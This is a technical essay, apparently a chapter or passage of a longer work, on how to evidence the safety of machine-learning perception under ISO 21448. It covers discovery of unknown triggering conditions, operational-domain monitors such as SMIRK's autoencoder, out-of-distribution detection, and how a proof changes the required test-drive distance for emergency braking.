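Adee states the method's central assumption, which is that a new cause must have left traces in the recordings. For example, data from European highways contain no traces of sand blowing across a desert road. A condition present on every drive, such as a badly mounted sensor, is also hard to find this way, because the learned tables include its effects as normal.

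A random split of the data will put most unusual scenes in the training data, where they influence the tables, although Adee and colleagues assume that such scenes occur only in the test data.

The method also relies on people. Someone has to mark the cars before the computer can count a missed detection, and an expert has to recognise the cause, which nobody could do in 29 of the 62 scenes. The annotations covered cars, so a failure to detect another object, such as a sofa on the road, would not have counted as a miss. The study did not look for false detections either, such as the road sign that ISO's example car mistakes for a vehicle.

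Software can now do some of this work for camera images. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model suggests reasons why a detector might fail, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and other suggestions come from automatic descriptions of the images. A second model, which can interpret images, scores how well each object fits each suggestion, and the system keeps a suggestion if errors become more common as the score rises. This method could provide the missing label for cars on trailers without anyone reviewing the recordings by hand.

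However, the test results provide little evidence about whether the system can find unforeseen causes, because it could score only by finding kinds of error that researchers had already named. Three researchers defined 42 kinds of error for the benchmark, and annotators spent 1,500 hours finding examples. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer wherever an error did not belong to one of those kinds. On detection tasks, the system's top ten results had a precision of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative.

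*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) takes another approach, starting with a fixed list of attributes. The method automatically labels images with these attributes, corrects for labelling mistakes and ranks the combinations with the worst errors. It can find a bad combination that nobody suspected, but only among the listed attributes.

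### Edge cases written by language models

A team can try to provoke failures in simulation instead of waiting for them on the road. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to design the tests. They test a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in a circular room, in order, without hitting obstacles. The robot senses its surroundings with seven lidar beams.

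The process runs in a loop on a laptop:

1. One language model reads descriptions of the room, the robot and its requirements, and writes several layouts of obstacles and tiles.
2. A second model criticises each layout, and the first revises it.
3. The simulator runs each layout 50 times, because the robot's decisions are partly random.
4. If the robot finishes at most 45 runs, has more than 24 collisions or visits fewer than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes similar layouts. Otherwise it has to write something different from the recent ones.

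If the robot violates a safety requirement in a layout, the framework flags the layout as an area 3 scenario. Engineers then treat it as area 2 and look for a remedy. This fits the "examined" meaning of "known", since nobody knew before the run how the robot would behave in that layout.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot succeeded in 82.0% and 79.6% of runs in the random sets, and less often in the layouts from the language models. But the models' layouts usually had ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, while the random layouts had one to 20 tiles and often fewer obstacles. A comparison with equally full random layouts would show how much the models' designs contributed to the lower success rate.

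The framework identified two triggering conditions: a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, and a blocked tile that forces the robot to reverse although it has no lidar at the back. Over 50 runs in one layout with a dense cluster, the robot had 144 collisions and timed out twice. The models then revised the layout to leave a clear corridor near the start. Collisions fell to 89, but timeouts rose to 15.

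To find out which feature of a layout causes trouble, the researchers look for common themes in the language model's descriptions. The model writes these before the simulation, so they give only the intended effect of each layout. In one description, the layout blocks the most direct routes, yet the robot completed all 50 runs there without a collision. Logs of the robot's movements would be better evidence, but the team did not keep them because the files were too large.

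### Whether a fixed vocabulary can contain an unlisted attribute

Every layout specifies only the position, orientation and size of each obstacle, and the number and wall position of each tile. These fields cannot represent a wet floor, a glass wall or dirt on the lidar. If the language model adds a new field, the software that checks its output treats it as an error. The simulator would build a dry floor even if the model's description included a wet one.

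The vocabulary does allow patterns that nobody has named. For example, "dense cluster near the start" follows from the positions of several obstacles, even though the layout has no field for it. Engineers who find such a pattern learn something new about attributes they had already listed. A proof for every permitted layout would cover all such patterns, but it would not cover the wet floor.

This limitation predates language models. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* examined 159 articles on generating driving scenarios and found that none of the automated approaches covered every element likely to matter on real roads. Missing elements included gravel, yellow lane markings, a broken traffic light bulb, motorbikes and snow. The reviewers used their own expertise to find these gaps. People can add such elements by hand, but according to the review, this does not scale to large numbers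 of scenarios.

In the review, a scenario is known if it comes from real observations, an existing database or an expert's design, and unknown otherwise. A program that combines listed elements in a new way therefore produces an unknown scenario. The combination may well be dangerous, and finding it is useful. But if gravel is not among the listed elements, no combination the program tries will include it.

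Hodge and colleagues plan to add moving obstacles, which will require extending the vocabulary, and they mention that the framework could investigate a night mode. People chose the attributes before the search began, as they did with camera angle and sun altitude in the verification studies. A language model might be more useful if a team asked it to propose missing fields instead of new layouts. Its training data includes many more accounts of driving than any engineer has read, though it would probably also miss a condition that appears in none of them.

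### Alternating observation and proof

Recorded drives can reveal that cars on trailers matter, but they include only some heights and spacings. A proof can cover every height and spacing within declared bounds, but only after someone has added trailers to the domain. A team could alternate between the two:

1. The statistical search flags scenes with missed cars, and an expert notices the trailers.
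2. Annotators label trailers in old and new recordings, and the team checks on drives it has not yet used whether the detector misses more of the cars on them.
3. Engineers write a formula that produces lidar points for cars on a trailer, with bounds on their height above the road and the gaps between them.
4. A verifier looks for a proof or a counterexample within those bounds. Engineers test any counterexample with a real trailer.
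5. After retraining or restricting the system and repeating the proof, the team continues to record missed cars.

The third step is the hardest. Traffic density, the one condition the Bosch experts accepted, has levels such as "low" and "very high", which describe a whole scene. A verifier needs the positions of the individual cars, or another description from which it can calculate lidar points.

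The proof helps with the fifth step. When the Bayesian network assigns a missed car a probability of 0.02, an expert can reasonably attribute the miss to chance, since one is expected in every 50 such cases. But if the detector misses a car on a trailer whose height and spacing lie within the verified bounds, chance can't explain the miss. Engineers can compare the recorded lidar points with those the formula can produce. If the recording lies outside that set, either the formula is inaccurate or something unlisted, perhaps a tarpaulin over the car, has changed the points. If it lies inside, they should suspect an error in the proof or a difference between the verified network and the one in the vehicle.

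Finding a new attribute can make the evidence look worse by showing that an earlier limit was too low. In the invented example of a million driving hours, once monitoring reveals the mud on the lens, the 8,000 affected hours no longer count as proved, and the upper limit on area 3 rises from 180,000 hours to 188,000.

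## Restricting operation to the domain for which there is evidence

A team that cannot list every triggering condition can still limit where its system operates. For example, a car could switch off a camera function whenever the images fall outside the range for which the team has evidence. If mud covered the lens, the driver would then lose that function, but the car would not react wrongly to the images, even if the team had never considered mud.

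ISO 21448 allows a system's operation to be restricted. The 2022 edition has a subclause on functional restrictions, followed by one on handing over authority. The 2019 document gives examples of increasing severity. Lane keeping can reduce its steering when its sensors cannot clearly detect the lane. If afternoon sun blinds the camera, the car can continue with restricted authority, using radar and other sensors. If a snowstorm blinds every sensor, the car prompts the driver to take over, and that handover must not create a new risk.

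Somebody had to think of each of these conditions in advance. In 2019, ISO described recognising an exit from the operational design domain (ODD) as recognising "a known unsupported environmental condition". To detect an unlisted condition, the car needs a monitor that reacts to unfamiliar inputs whatever their cause.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that enforcing the ODD is part of safety. By default, the autonomous system has to keep the vehicle inside its ODD, and it might have to refuse to start a trip.

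An effective restriction can remove the hazard from a scenario that nobody has identified, which a proof cannot do. If the monitor reacts to mud and the fallback is safe, the muddy scenario moves directly from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 4 (unknown and not hazardous).

### A braking system for one pedestrian on an empty road

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that brakes automatically for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code with a complete *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

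The ODD is deliberately minimal. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight, with the sun overhead and no dirt on the sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

SMIRK decides whether to brake as follows:

1. The radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
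2. A network with about 7.5 million parameters searches the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. If it does, and the object also passes some simple rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly, the car brakes with full force.

The second network is an *autoencoder*, which compresses a picture into far fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar pictures well, so a large difference between the two suggests that the picture is unfamiliar. If the mean squared difference exceeds 0.004, SMIRK does not brake and leaves control to the driver. After one rejection, it treats the object as an anomaly regardless of what later images show.

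This detector can only cancel braking. If the first network overlooks an unusual pedestrian, the picture never reaches the detector. Borg and colleagues added it to prevent *ghost braking*, in which the car brakes for something other than a pedestrian. They judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but has no chance to counteract ghost braking.

### What the detector changed in the tests

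The simulator supplied eight human figures and five simple shapes, such as cones. The team trained the pedestrian network on three figures and the cylinder. For the final test, it held back a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, the cube and the pyramid. Engineers who had not developed the network ran this test on 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Network alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|
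| Correct detections in at least 93% of images within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most 3% of five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the detector, the network failed the third requirement. About half of its false detections were pyramids. The others were children it had found but outlined inaccurately, which counts as an error even though braking would have been correct. The detector rejected every simple shape.

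The detector also rejected thousands of correct detections. Within 50 metres, the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 165 to 2,927. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses (92%). The first network recognised him in those images, but the detector rejected the result. Male road workers belong to the declared ODD, but the training data contained none.

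The last requirement has two versions. The list of requirements allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, while the results table allows 3%. The network alone meets both versions, but SMIRK with the detector meets only the looser one.

Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system. From 2,430 combinations of starting point, distance, figure, speeds and angle, they selected 25 scenarios that together contain every pair of settings. The car braked for the pedestrian in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. Four of the 25 scenarios used the construction worker, and the car avoided him each time, so the cancelled detections did not cause a collision in these tests. In 13 further scenarios with simple shapes, SMIRK never braked for the shape. The system also passed all repetitions in which the numbers were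 varied by up to 10%.

### How the safety case argues from SOTIF

The team began with the SOTIF process. A workshop identified the two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking, and the team derived the network's requirements from them. For the evidence, it used AMLAS, a University of York method that prescribes 34 documents, from data requirements to a log of known errors. The main claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the ODD.

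Borg and colleagues chose testing over formal verification because they considered formal methods less mature for a network this complex. The case also includes document inspections and design reasoning, but its evidence about the network's performance is statistical. The number of images makes that evidence look stronger than it is. The 208,884 final test images came from 1,888 scripted scenarios with only three human figures, so the sample size for judging how the system copes with an unfamiliar appearance is closer to three than to the number of images.

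The argument also covers only simulation, and the team stresses that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scene barely varies apart from moving clouds, and only scripted objects appear in it.

The ODD excludes dirt, darkness and fog, but SMIRK has no dedicated check for them. The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But the background dominated the simple shapes, so the final version examines only the area around the detected object. The autoencoder is also inactive for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians.

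### A noise threshold for each driving scenario

SMIRK has one ODD for everything it does. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) proposes different limits for different driving tasks. They tested Alpamayo R1, a *vision-language-action model* with 10 billion parameters. It takes camera images and produces a planned path of 64 points and a sentence explaining the plan, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking.

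The two NVIDIA researchers ran the model on 1,996 recordings of real driving, both unaltered and with each of eight changes to the images: four levels of random pixel noise, two levels of fog, one darker version and one brighter version. The noise levels, σ = 10, 30, 50 and 70, are the standard deviations of the random changes to the pixel values.

For each run, they measured the average distance between the planned path and the true one. The threshold is the highest tested σ at which this error, averaged over the recordings, stays less than 15% above the error without noise. For all recordings together it is 50. These are the results for the six kinds of scenario with at least 30 recordings:

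| Scenario | Recordings | Error without noise | Threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 10 to 70 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 30 to 70 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 30 to 70 |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 50 to 70 |

The overall threshold is too strict for the last four because it averages them with lane keeping and following, which tolerate less noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that traffic lights and crossing vehicles remain visible through heavy noise, whereas following a car requires a continuous estimate of its distance. A seventh scenario, moving slightly right around an obstacle, had a threshold of only 30, but that figure is based on seven recordings.

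The evidence for separate thresholds is weaker than it appears from the table. Across the classified recordings, the average error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres and the limit was 2.209, so the overall threshold would have been 70 if the error had been 5 millimetres smaller. All six intervals include both 50 and 70. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their recordings, the threshold was 70 in only 56% of samples for stop signals and 58% for intersections. For right turns it was 70 in 97.5% of samples, but there the error fell as noise increased, which the researchers attribute to the small sample.

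A percentage limit also allows more additional error in scenarios where the model already drives less accurately, 47 centimetres in a right turn but 20 in lane keeping. The larger allowance may explain part of the difference in thresholds.

### Severity, and the clauses of ISO 21448

To grade severity, Priyadershi and Frtunikj took the 5,443 altered runs in which the model's explanation changed and measured how far the planned path moved from the path without the alteration, aggregated over all 64 points. This distance averaged 21.8 metres, compared with about 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. The distance did not depend on how much of the wording changed.

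They then fitted a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of bell curves, to these distances. Six curves fitted best, with averages from 5.3 to 124.2 metres, and they treated each curve as a severity band. The top two bands contain about 5% of the runs. These bands contain 11.8% of changed runs at stop signals and 8.8% at intersections, but 2.9% in lane keeping. Mistaking "stop" for "go" alters the whole path, while a lane-keeping error usually alters it slightly.

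A scenario can therefore have both a loose noise threshold and severe failures. The bands measure distance rather than harm, because the data contain no collisions or near misses. They also include runs with fog and altered brightness, so they do not show what happens when noise alone exceeds the threshold. A looser threshold also does not mean that the model changes its explanation less often. By the paper's counts, the explanation changed in 36% of altered runs at intersections and 26% in lane keeping.

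The researchers map the results to ISO 21448 as follows:

| Result | Clause |
|---|---|
| Noise threshold for the scenario | 5.2, specification of the functionality |
| Noise at which the threshold is exceeded | 7.3, analysis of triggering conditions |
| Share of changed runs in the top two bands | 6.4, risk evaluation |
| Threshold and share together | 6.5, acceptance criteria for the residual risk |
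| The complete argument | 12, release |

A scenario passes if the noise is within its threshold and the share of severe failures is within a set limit. The paper leaves the choice of that limit open and describes the analysis as exploratory because automotive safety standards do not yet cover such models.

Separate thresholds would also be awkward to enforce, because the car would have to both measure the noise and recognise the scenario. At a noise level of 60, it would be allowed to drive through an intersection but not along the road leading to it.

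### A sampled threshold and a proved bound

The threshold of 50 is based on runs at noise levels of 10, 30 and 50. Nobody tested 40, and in simulated steering a network can do worse at an intermediate fog strength than at full strength. Each recording was also run only once per noise level, so another random pattern of the same strength might produce a different path. Because the threshold limits an average, a scenario can pass even if some of its runs go badly wrong.

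A proved bound, like those for simulated steering, covers every value in its range, including 40. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so a proof for random noise would have to cover every pattern up to some chosen limit. It would also have to handle a network about 70 times as large as the largest in the 2026 verification competition. Sampling is practical for a network of that size and uses real roads, so it is the more useful method for now. But the resulting limit on operation is an estimate, and the system would still fail occasionally even if a monitor enforced that limit perfectly.

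### If a monitor recognised every exit

Suppose a team has a proof that rules out the failure within some region of inputs, and a monitor that recognises every input outside that region and switches the car to a safe fallback. As long as the proof holds for the vehicle as a whole, the network can no longer cause hazardous behaviour in any condition, listed or unlisted. Unknown conditions outside the region lead only to a loss of service, because the function does not act there.

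In the invented example of a million driving hours, the proof covered 800,000 hours, and 10,000 of the remaining 200,000 were hazardous. A perfect monitor would remove all 10,000 hazardous hours, but it would also interrupt the function for the other 190,000, in which the car would have driven safely.

Such a monitor is easy to build for some regions, because a computer can check exactly whether an image lies in a given pixel ball or follows a given neuron pattern. But pixel balls of the usual size covered none of the MNIST test images, so in a car with that monitor, the function would hardly ever be available. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes the SOTIF goal as limiting the share of unsafe scenarios while keeping a reasonable level of availability.

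The fallback has to be safe too. When SMIRK rejects the construction worker, its fallback is the driver, who may not have seen him. If the driver hasn't, the restriction turns a scenario the network had handled correctly into one in which the car does not brake. In 2019, ISO called for checking, before a system's release, whether it can reach a state without unreasonable risk using only the specified driver intervention, taking foreseeable misuse into account. The operator in Tempe would not have been a safe fallback because she was watching her phone.

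### Measured error rates

Exact monitors reject too many inputs, so engineers use detectors that estimate how unfamiliar an input is. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) compares three of them on four image classifiers. The simplest rejects an image if the classifier's highest class probability is low. *ODIN* first alters the image slightly in a way that affects familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. *OpenMax* uses statistics from the training data to estimate the probability that an image belongs to an unknown class.

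All three depend on the response of the classifier they supervise, and a classifier can respond confidently to a kind of input it was not trained on. The VGG16 network reacted more strongly to random noise than to real photographs. Its detectors would have had to reject between 97.7% and 99.8% of the familiar photographs to catch 95% of the noise images.

The classifier DenseNet-121 gave the best results overall. The table shows the share of familiar pictures that ODIN rejected with this classifier when set to catch 95% of each kind of unfamiliar picture. In the million-hour example, 970,000 hours are inside the declared domain and 30,000 are outside. The last column applies the rejection rates to the hours inside, treating them as familiar pictures.

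| Unfamiliar pictures | Familiar pictures rejected | Familiar hours interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.68% | 74,000 |
| House numbers | 10.37% | 101,000 |
| Photographs from Tiny ImageNet | 55.75% | 541,000 |

In every row, the detector misses 5% of the 30,000 hours outside the domain, or 1,500 hours. Of those 30,000 hours, 1,000 were hazardous. If the misses were random, 50 hazardous hours would remain. But a picture that the classifier confidently gets wrong is also likely to pass a detector that relies on the classifier's confidence. In the worst case, all 1,000 hazardous hours are among the 1,500 missed, and the restriction removes none of them.

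The photographs are a hard test, partly because some show the same kinds of object as the training data. Rates per image also do not convert directly into rates per hour, since a car could combine several frames before it reacts. Choosing the detector's setting is the larger difficulty, because a detector set for house numbers would catch fewer than 95% of the photographs, and no team can measure the detection rate for a condition it has not thought of.

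Retraining the classifier can also invalidate an earlier measurement of the detector. Henriksson and colleagues compared classifiers whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They found that a standard measure of how well the detector separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures varied by up to 10 points for the photographs and 20 for the house numbers.

### Checking a landing against the shape of the runway

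Another option is to check whether the network's answer is physically possible. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* for a network that locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image. The network also estimates its own error for each corner. They warn that these estimates are reliable only for images on which the network generalises well, and that on unfamiliar images it can be badly wrong while highly confident.

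They therefore adapted a check from satellite navigation, in which a receiver tests whether its distances to several satellites are consistent with a single position:

1. Calculate the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners, given the runway's known dimensions.
2. Calculate where the corners should appear from that position.
3. Divide each discrepancy by the network's estimated error, square the results and add them up.
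4. Reject the prediction if the sum is larger than chance would explain.

Four corners have eight image coordinates, while position and orientation take six numbers, so the two extra coordinates can show whether the predicted corners are inconsistent with each other. If the error estimates are right, the sum of squared residuals, weighted by those estimates, follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and a limit of 9.21 would reject 1% of sound predictions.

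In the test, Valentin and colleagues moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the predictions for their validation images. No aircraft position fits the resulting corners, and the sums were clearly separate from those for the unaltered predictions. The test used only one artificial type of error, but the check does not depend on an error's cause. Dirt on the lens or unusual runway markings could trigger it even if nobody had listed them in advance.

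The check misses errors that are consistent with one another. With eight coordinates and six unknowns, small errors in six of eight independent directions cannot be told apart from a change in the aircraft's position or orientation. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated ones. If the network marked the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, those corners would be perfectly consistent with one another, and the aircraft would calculate the wrong position. The method also requires an object whose dimensions are known in advance, such as some road signs, so it would not work for pedestrians.

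## Automatic emergency braking: the test distance that remains after a proof

Even with a restricted domain, a manufacturer has to show before release that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. The usual evidence is test driving on public roads, which can run to millions of kilometres for a single hazard. A proof that replaced part of that driving would save a lot of money, even if it left area 3 (unknown and hazardous) unchanged.

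Annex C of ISO 21448 includes an example calculation of the length of such a drive for automatic emergency braking. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental reconstruct the example, then assess ten ways to shorten the drive. None of the ten is a formal proof, but the formula in the example also shows how a proof would affect the length of the drive.

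### From rear-end collisions to a limit on false braking

The hazardous behaviour is unintended braking. The system detects an obstacle that isn't there, the car brakes, and the car behind runs into it or a passenger falls. Under clause 6, a team can set a hazardous behaviour aside if every resulting hazard is generally controllable or harmless. Rear-end collisions are neither, so the team can't set unintended braking aside.

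The team then needs an *acceptance criterion*, which ISO (2022) defines as a criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. For lane keeping, a team might compare an unwanted steering intervention with a gust of wind that drivers are known to handle, without setting a rate. For the emergency brake, Annex C does use a rate, requiring that the system brake unintentionally no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues read this as a *positive risk balance*, meaning that a system built to prevent rear-end collisions must not cause more of them than it could prevent.

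The number comes from traffic statistics. If people drive *M* kilometres a year and have *N* rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is *M*/*N*. For example, a hypothetical country where people drive 500 billion kilometres and have 500,000 rear-end collisions a year averages one collision per million kilometres. For a cautious estimate, the team uses the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions. It can also apply a safety factor and a second factor for collisions in which the human driver in front had good reason to brake.

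This benchmark is strict in that it treats every false braking as if it caused a collision, but lenient in that it allows a system to cause as many rear-end collisions as humans do. Emergency braking systems cannot prevent all rear-end collisions, so such a system would do more harm than good.

### Three million kilometres without a false braking

A *validation target* is the value a team uses to argue that it has met the acceptance criterion. ISO gives the example of an endurance run that lasts a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour, and notes that one criterion may need several targets. For the emergency brake, the target is a distance.

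Let *A* be the highest acceptable rate of false braking per kilometre. Annex C uses a Poisson model, which assumes that false brakings occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. A system exactly at the limit then completes *d* kilometres without any false braking with probability exp(−*Ad*). The team chooses a small number α as the highest acceptable chance that a system at or beyond the limit passes by luck. Setting exp(−*Ad*) equal to α gives

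*d* = −ln(α) / *A*.

With α = 0.05 (95% confidence) and *A* equal to one false braking per million kilometres, both chosen for illustration, *d* is 3.0 million kilometres. At the 67% confidence used in ISO's example (α = 0.33), *d* is 1.1 million kilometres, and at 99% it is 4.6 million. The standard prescribes no confidence level, so two manufacturers with the same criterion could drive very different distances.

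Passing is difficult even for a good system. A car that brakes falsely once every 2 million kilometres is twice as good as required, but has only a 22% chance of completing the drive without a false braking. For a car that brakes falsely once every 10 million kilometres, the chance is 74%. If a false braking occurs, the team has failed the test. It cannot make up for the failure by driving further, because that would give a bad system a second chance to pass by luck. The team could plan from the start to allow one false braking, but would then have to drive 4.7 million kilometres.

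The calculation also depends on where the team drives. The rate of false braking is unlikely to be the same at noon as in low evening sun, so a single average makes sense only if the test routes contain the relevant conditions in realistic proportions. The team drives on public roads because the routes can include conditions that nobody has listed.

### The effect of a proof on the distance

The following arithmetic extends the example of Betschinske and colleagues, who do not calculate the effect of a proof. Suppose a proof rules out unintended braking on a share *c* of exposure. Any unintended braking then happens in the remaining share, 1 − *c*. If the rate there is *r*, the overall rate is (1 − *c*)*r*, so the car meets the criterion if *r* is at most *A*/(1 − *c*).

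In ordinary driving, only (1 − *c*)*d* of the *d* kilometres fall in the unproved conditions. A system at the limit completes them without an event with probability

exp(−(*A*/(1 − *c*)) × (1 − *c*)*d*) = exp(−*Ad*).

The share *c* cancels out, so the team still has to drive 3 million kilometres. Even before the proof, no event could have occurred in the proved conditions.

If the team drives only in the unproved conditions, all *d* kilometres count, and the required distance becomes

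*d* = (1 − *c*) × (−ln(α) / *A*).

| Proved share *c* | Acceptable rate in the rest | Ordinary driving | Driving only in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 per 1,000,000 km | 3.0 million km | 3.0 million km |
| 0.5 | 1 per 500,000 km | 3.0 million km | 1.5 million km |
| 0.9 | 1 per 100,000 km | 3.0 million km | 0.3 million km |
| 0.99 | 1 per 10,000 km | 3.0 million km | 0.03 million km |

For *c* = 0.9, an ordinary drive of 3 million kilometres includes 0.3 million in the unproved conditions. Driving only those 0.3 million kilometres would give the team the same evidence about the unproved conditions and save the other 2.7 million, but only if test drivers can seek those conditions out. They can if the conditions are night driving or a particular type of road. If the conditions are a few seconds of glare scattered through every trip, the drivers still have to cover the kilometres in between.

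The share *c* is also an estimate, perhaps from weather records and fleet data. Under Annex C's rule for combining two uncertain quantities, if one estimate can be wrong with probability α₁ and the other with α₂, the combined confidence is at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). Suppose the team's best estimate of the unproved share is 10%, but it is only 97.5% confident that the share is below 12%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the team has to use 12% and test the unproved part with α₂ = 0.025. This increases the test distance from 0.3 million to 0.44 million kilometres.

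### When the team cannot tell which kilometres are proved

The reduction requires a proof at vehicle level, so all three conditions that link a proof about inputs to a scenario must be met. A proof that the camera network never mistakes a sign for a vehicle isn't enough if the radar can make the car brake for a metal joint in a bridge. Even if that proof covers 90% of camera images, *c* for unintended braking is zero.

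The team also has to recognise on the road which conditions belong to the verified region. If it plans routes by listed attributes such as weather and time of day, it will get this wrong whenever an unlisted attribute matters. Suppose the lens is muddy for 1% of the distance driven, in both proved and unproved conditions, and the car brakes falsely once every 5,000 muddy kilometres. Mud alone then causes two false brakings per million kilometres driven, twice the acceptable rate.

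An ordinary drive of 3 million kilometres includes 30,000 muddy kilometres, with six false brakings expected, so the car would have about a 0.25% chance of passing. The shortened drive of 0.3 million kilometres includes only 3,000 muddy kilometres, with 0.6 false brakings expected, so the car would have a 55% chance of passing even though it is twice as dangerous as the criterion allows.

A monitor that checks each image against the verified region would correctly classify the kilometres driven with a muddy lens as unproved, but only once the car is on the road and the lens is dirty. To shorten the test drive, the team has to know beforehand where the unproved kilometres are. If nobody has listed the cause, the team can find them only by driving everywhere.

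The proof does little to reduce the test distance needed to find unknown hazards. The team would have noticed that the list of attributes was incomplete while driving the 2.7 million kilometres that the proof appears to make unnecessary.

### Other ways to shorten the drive

Betschinske and colleagues judge ten approaches by whether the saving can be quantified, what threatens the validity of the result, what practical use still requires, and how much the tester needs to know about the system's internals. They stress that the ratings are subjective.

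| Approach | Source of the saving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposing the acceptance criterion | Not every false braking causes harm | The factors may depend on one another |
| Decomposing the hazardous behaviour | A precursor is more frequent than the hazard | Figures from older systems may not carry over |
| Redundancy | Separate tests of independent channels | Channels may share a weakness |
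| Lower certainty | A larger α | The evidence becomes weaker |
| Sequential testing | Evaluation while data arrive | Little gain if no events occur |
| Bayesian statistics | Use of earlier knowledge | No standard way to express that knowledge |
| High-yield routes | More driving in difficult conditions | Correcting for the unusual mix |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolation from near misses | Choosing a measure of "near" |
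| Virtual field tests | Replay of old recordings | New sensors see differently |
| Scenario-based testing | Selected scenarios instead of distance | No accepted threshold for coverage |

High-yield routes come closest to the shortened drive after a proof. In principle, a team can drive more in difficult conditions and correct for this by giving each event there less weight, which is called *importance sampling*. In the extreme case, the team would drive only in the unproved conditions, and with *c* = 0.9 each false braking would count as a tenth of one. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied importance sampling to road tests of this kind. They also warn that a route may correlate with failures without containing their cause.

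They make one exception, for conditions in which the system is guaranteed to be inactive. A team can leave these out and the test will still be valid. Conditions covered by a proof are similar, since they cannot cause false braking either, but it is much easier to establish that the system is inactive than that a proof applies to a particular stretch of road.

Decomposing the acceptance criterion can shorten the test as much as a proof can, without any verification. If only one false braking in ten leads to a collision, the acceptable rate of false braking rises tenfold and the test distance falls to 0.3 million kilometres. The shorter test still takes place in ordinary traffic, so it keeps the realistic mix of conditions, but it exposes the car to fewer unlisted ones. It also relies on the one-in-ten figure being right for the new car.

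Decomposing the hazardous behaviour does not necessarily reduce the test distance. Suppose the system brakes for only one in 50 of its false collision predictions. The acceptable rate of false predictions is then one per 20,000 kilometres, which a team can check quickly. But to show with 97.5% confidence that the system brakes for no more than one in 50, the team needs 183 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. At one per 20,000 kilometres, collecting them takes about 3.7 million kilometres, more than the original test. Betschinske and colleagues describe avoiding this by running the new software on recordings from earlier systems, but nobody has yet shown how to establish that the old recordings give a valid estimate.

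The choice of statistics alone can reduce the required test distance. Bayesian methods start from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the rate before the test. A flat prior gives the same 3.0 million kilometres as Annex C. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives about 1.9 million for the same criterion and confidence because it places more weight on rates near zero. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for including earlier knowledge. This seems right, since the reduction of 1.1 million kilometres doesn't come from any additional evidence about the car.

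A proof could contribute most directly to scenario-based testing. One method the paper describes has four steps: identify the scenarios in the operational design domain, determine how often each occurs, simulate the system's response and add up the expected number of undesired events. The third step samples particular parameter values, on the assumption that nothing unexpected happens between them. Betschinske and colleagues say this assumption does not hold in general, and they cite a survey that found no method for guaranteeing it. A proof over the whole parameter range would make the assumption unnecessary for the scenarios it covers.

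It would not help with the first two steps, which depend on driving data. Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible for a scenario description to include every real-world influence. They conclude that none of the approaches can fully replace field testing. They expect some dependence on it to remain even if scenario-based methods mature, because checking coverage requires data from the road.

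### Level 3 and the wording of ISO/TS 5083

With automatic emergency braking, a human drives and the system intervenes for a few seconds. At Level 3, the system drives and the person in the driver's seat only has to take over on request. The relevant benchmark may then be injuries or deaths, which are much rarer per kilometre than rear-end collisions. A hypothetical criterion of one event per 100 million kilometres would require 300 million event-free kilometres. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper that BMW Group and other companies published in 2019, cites an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that purely statistical evidence would require hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

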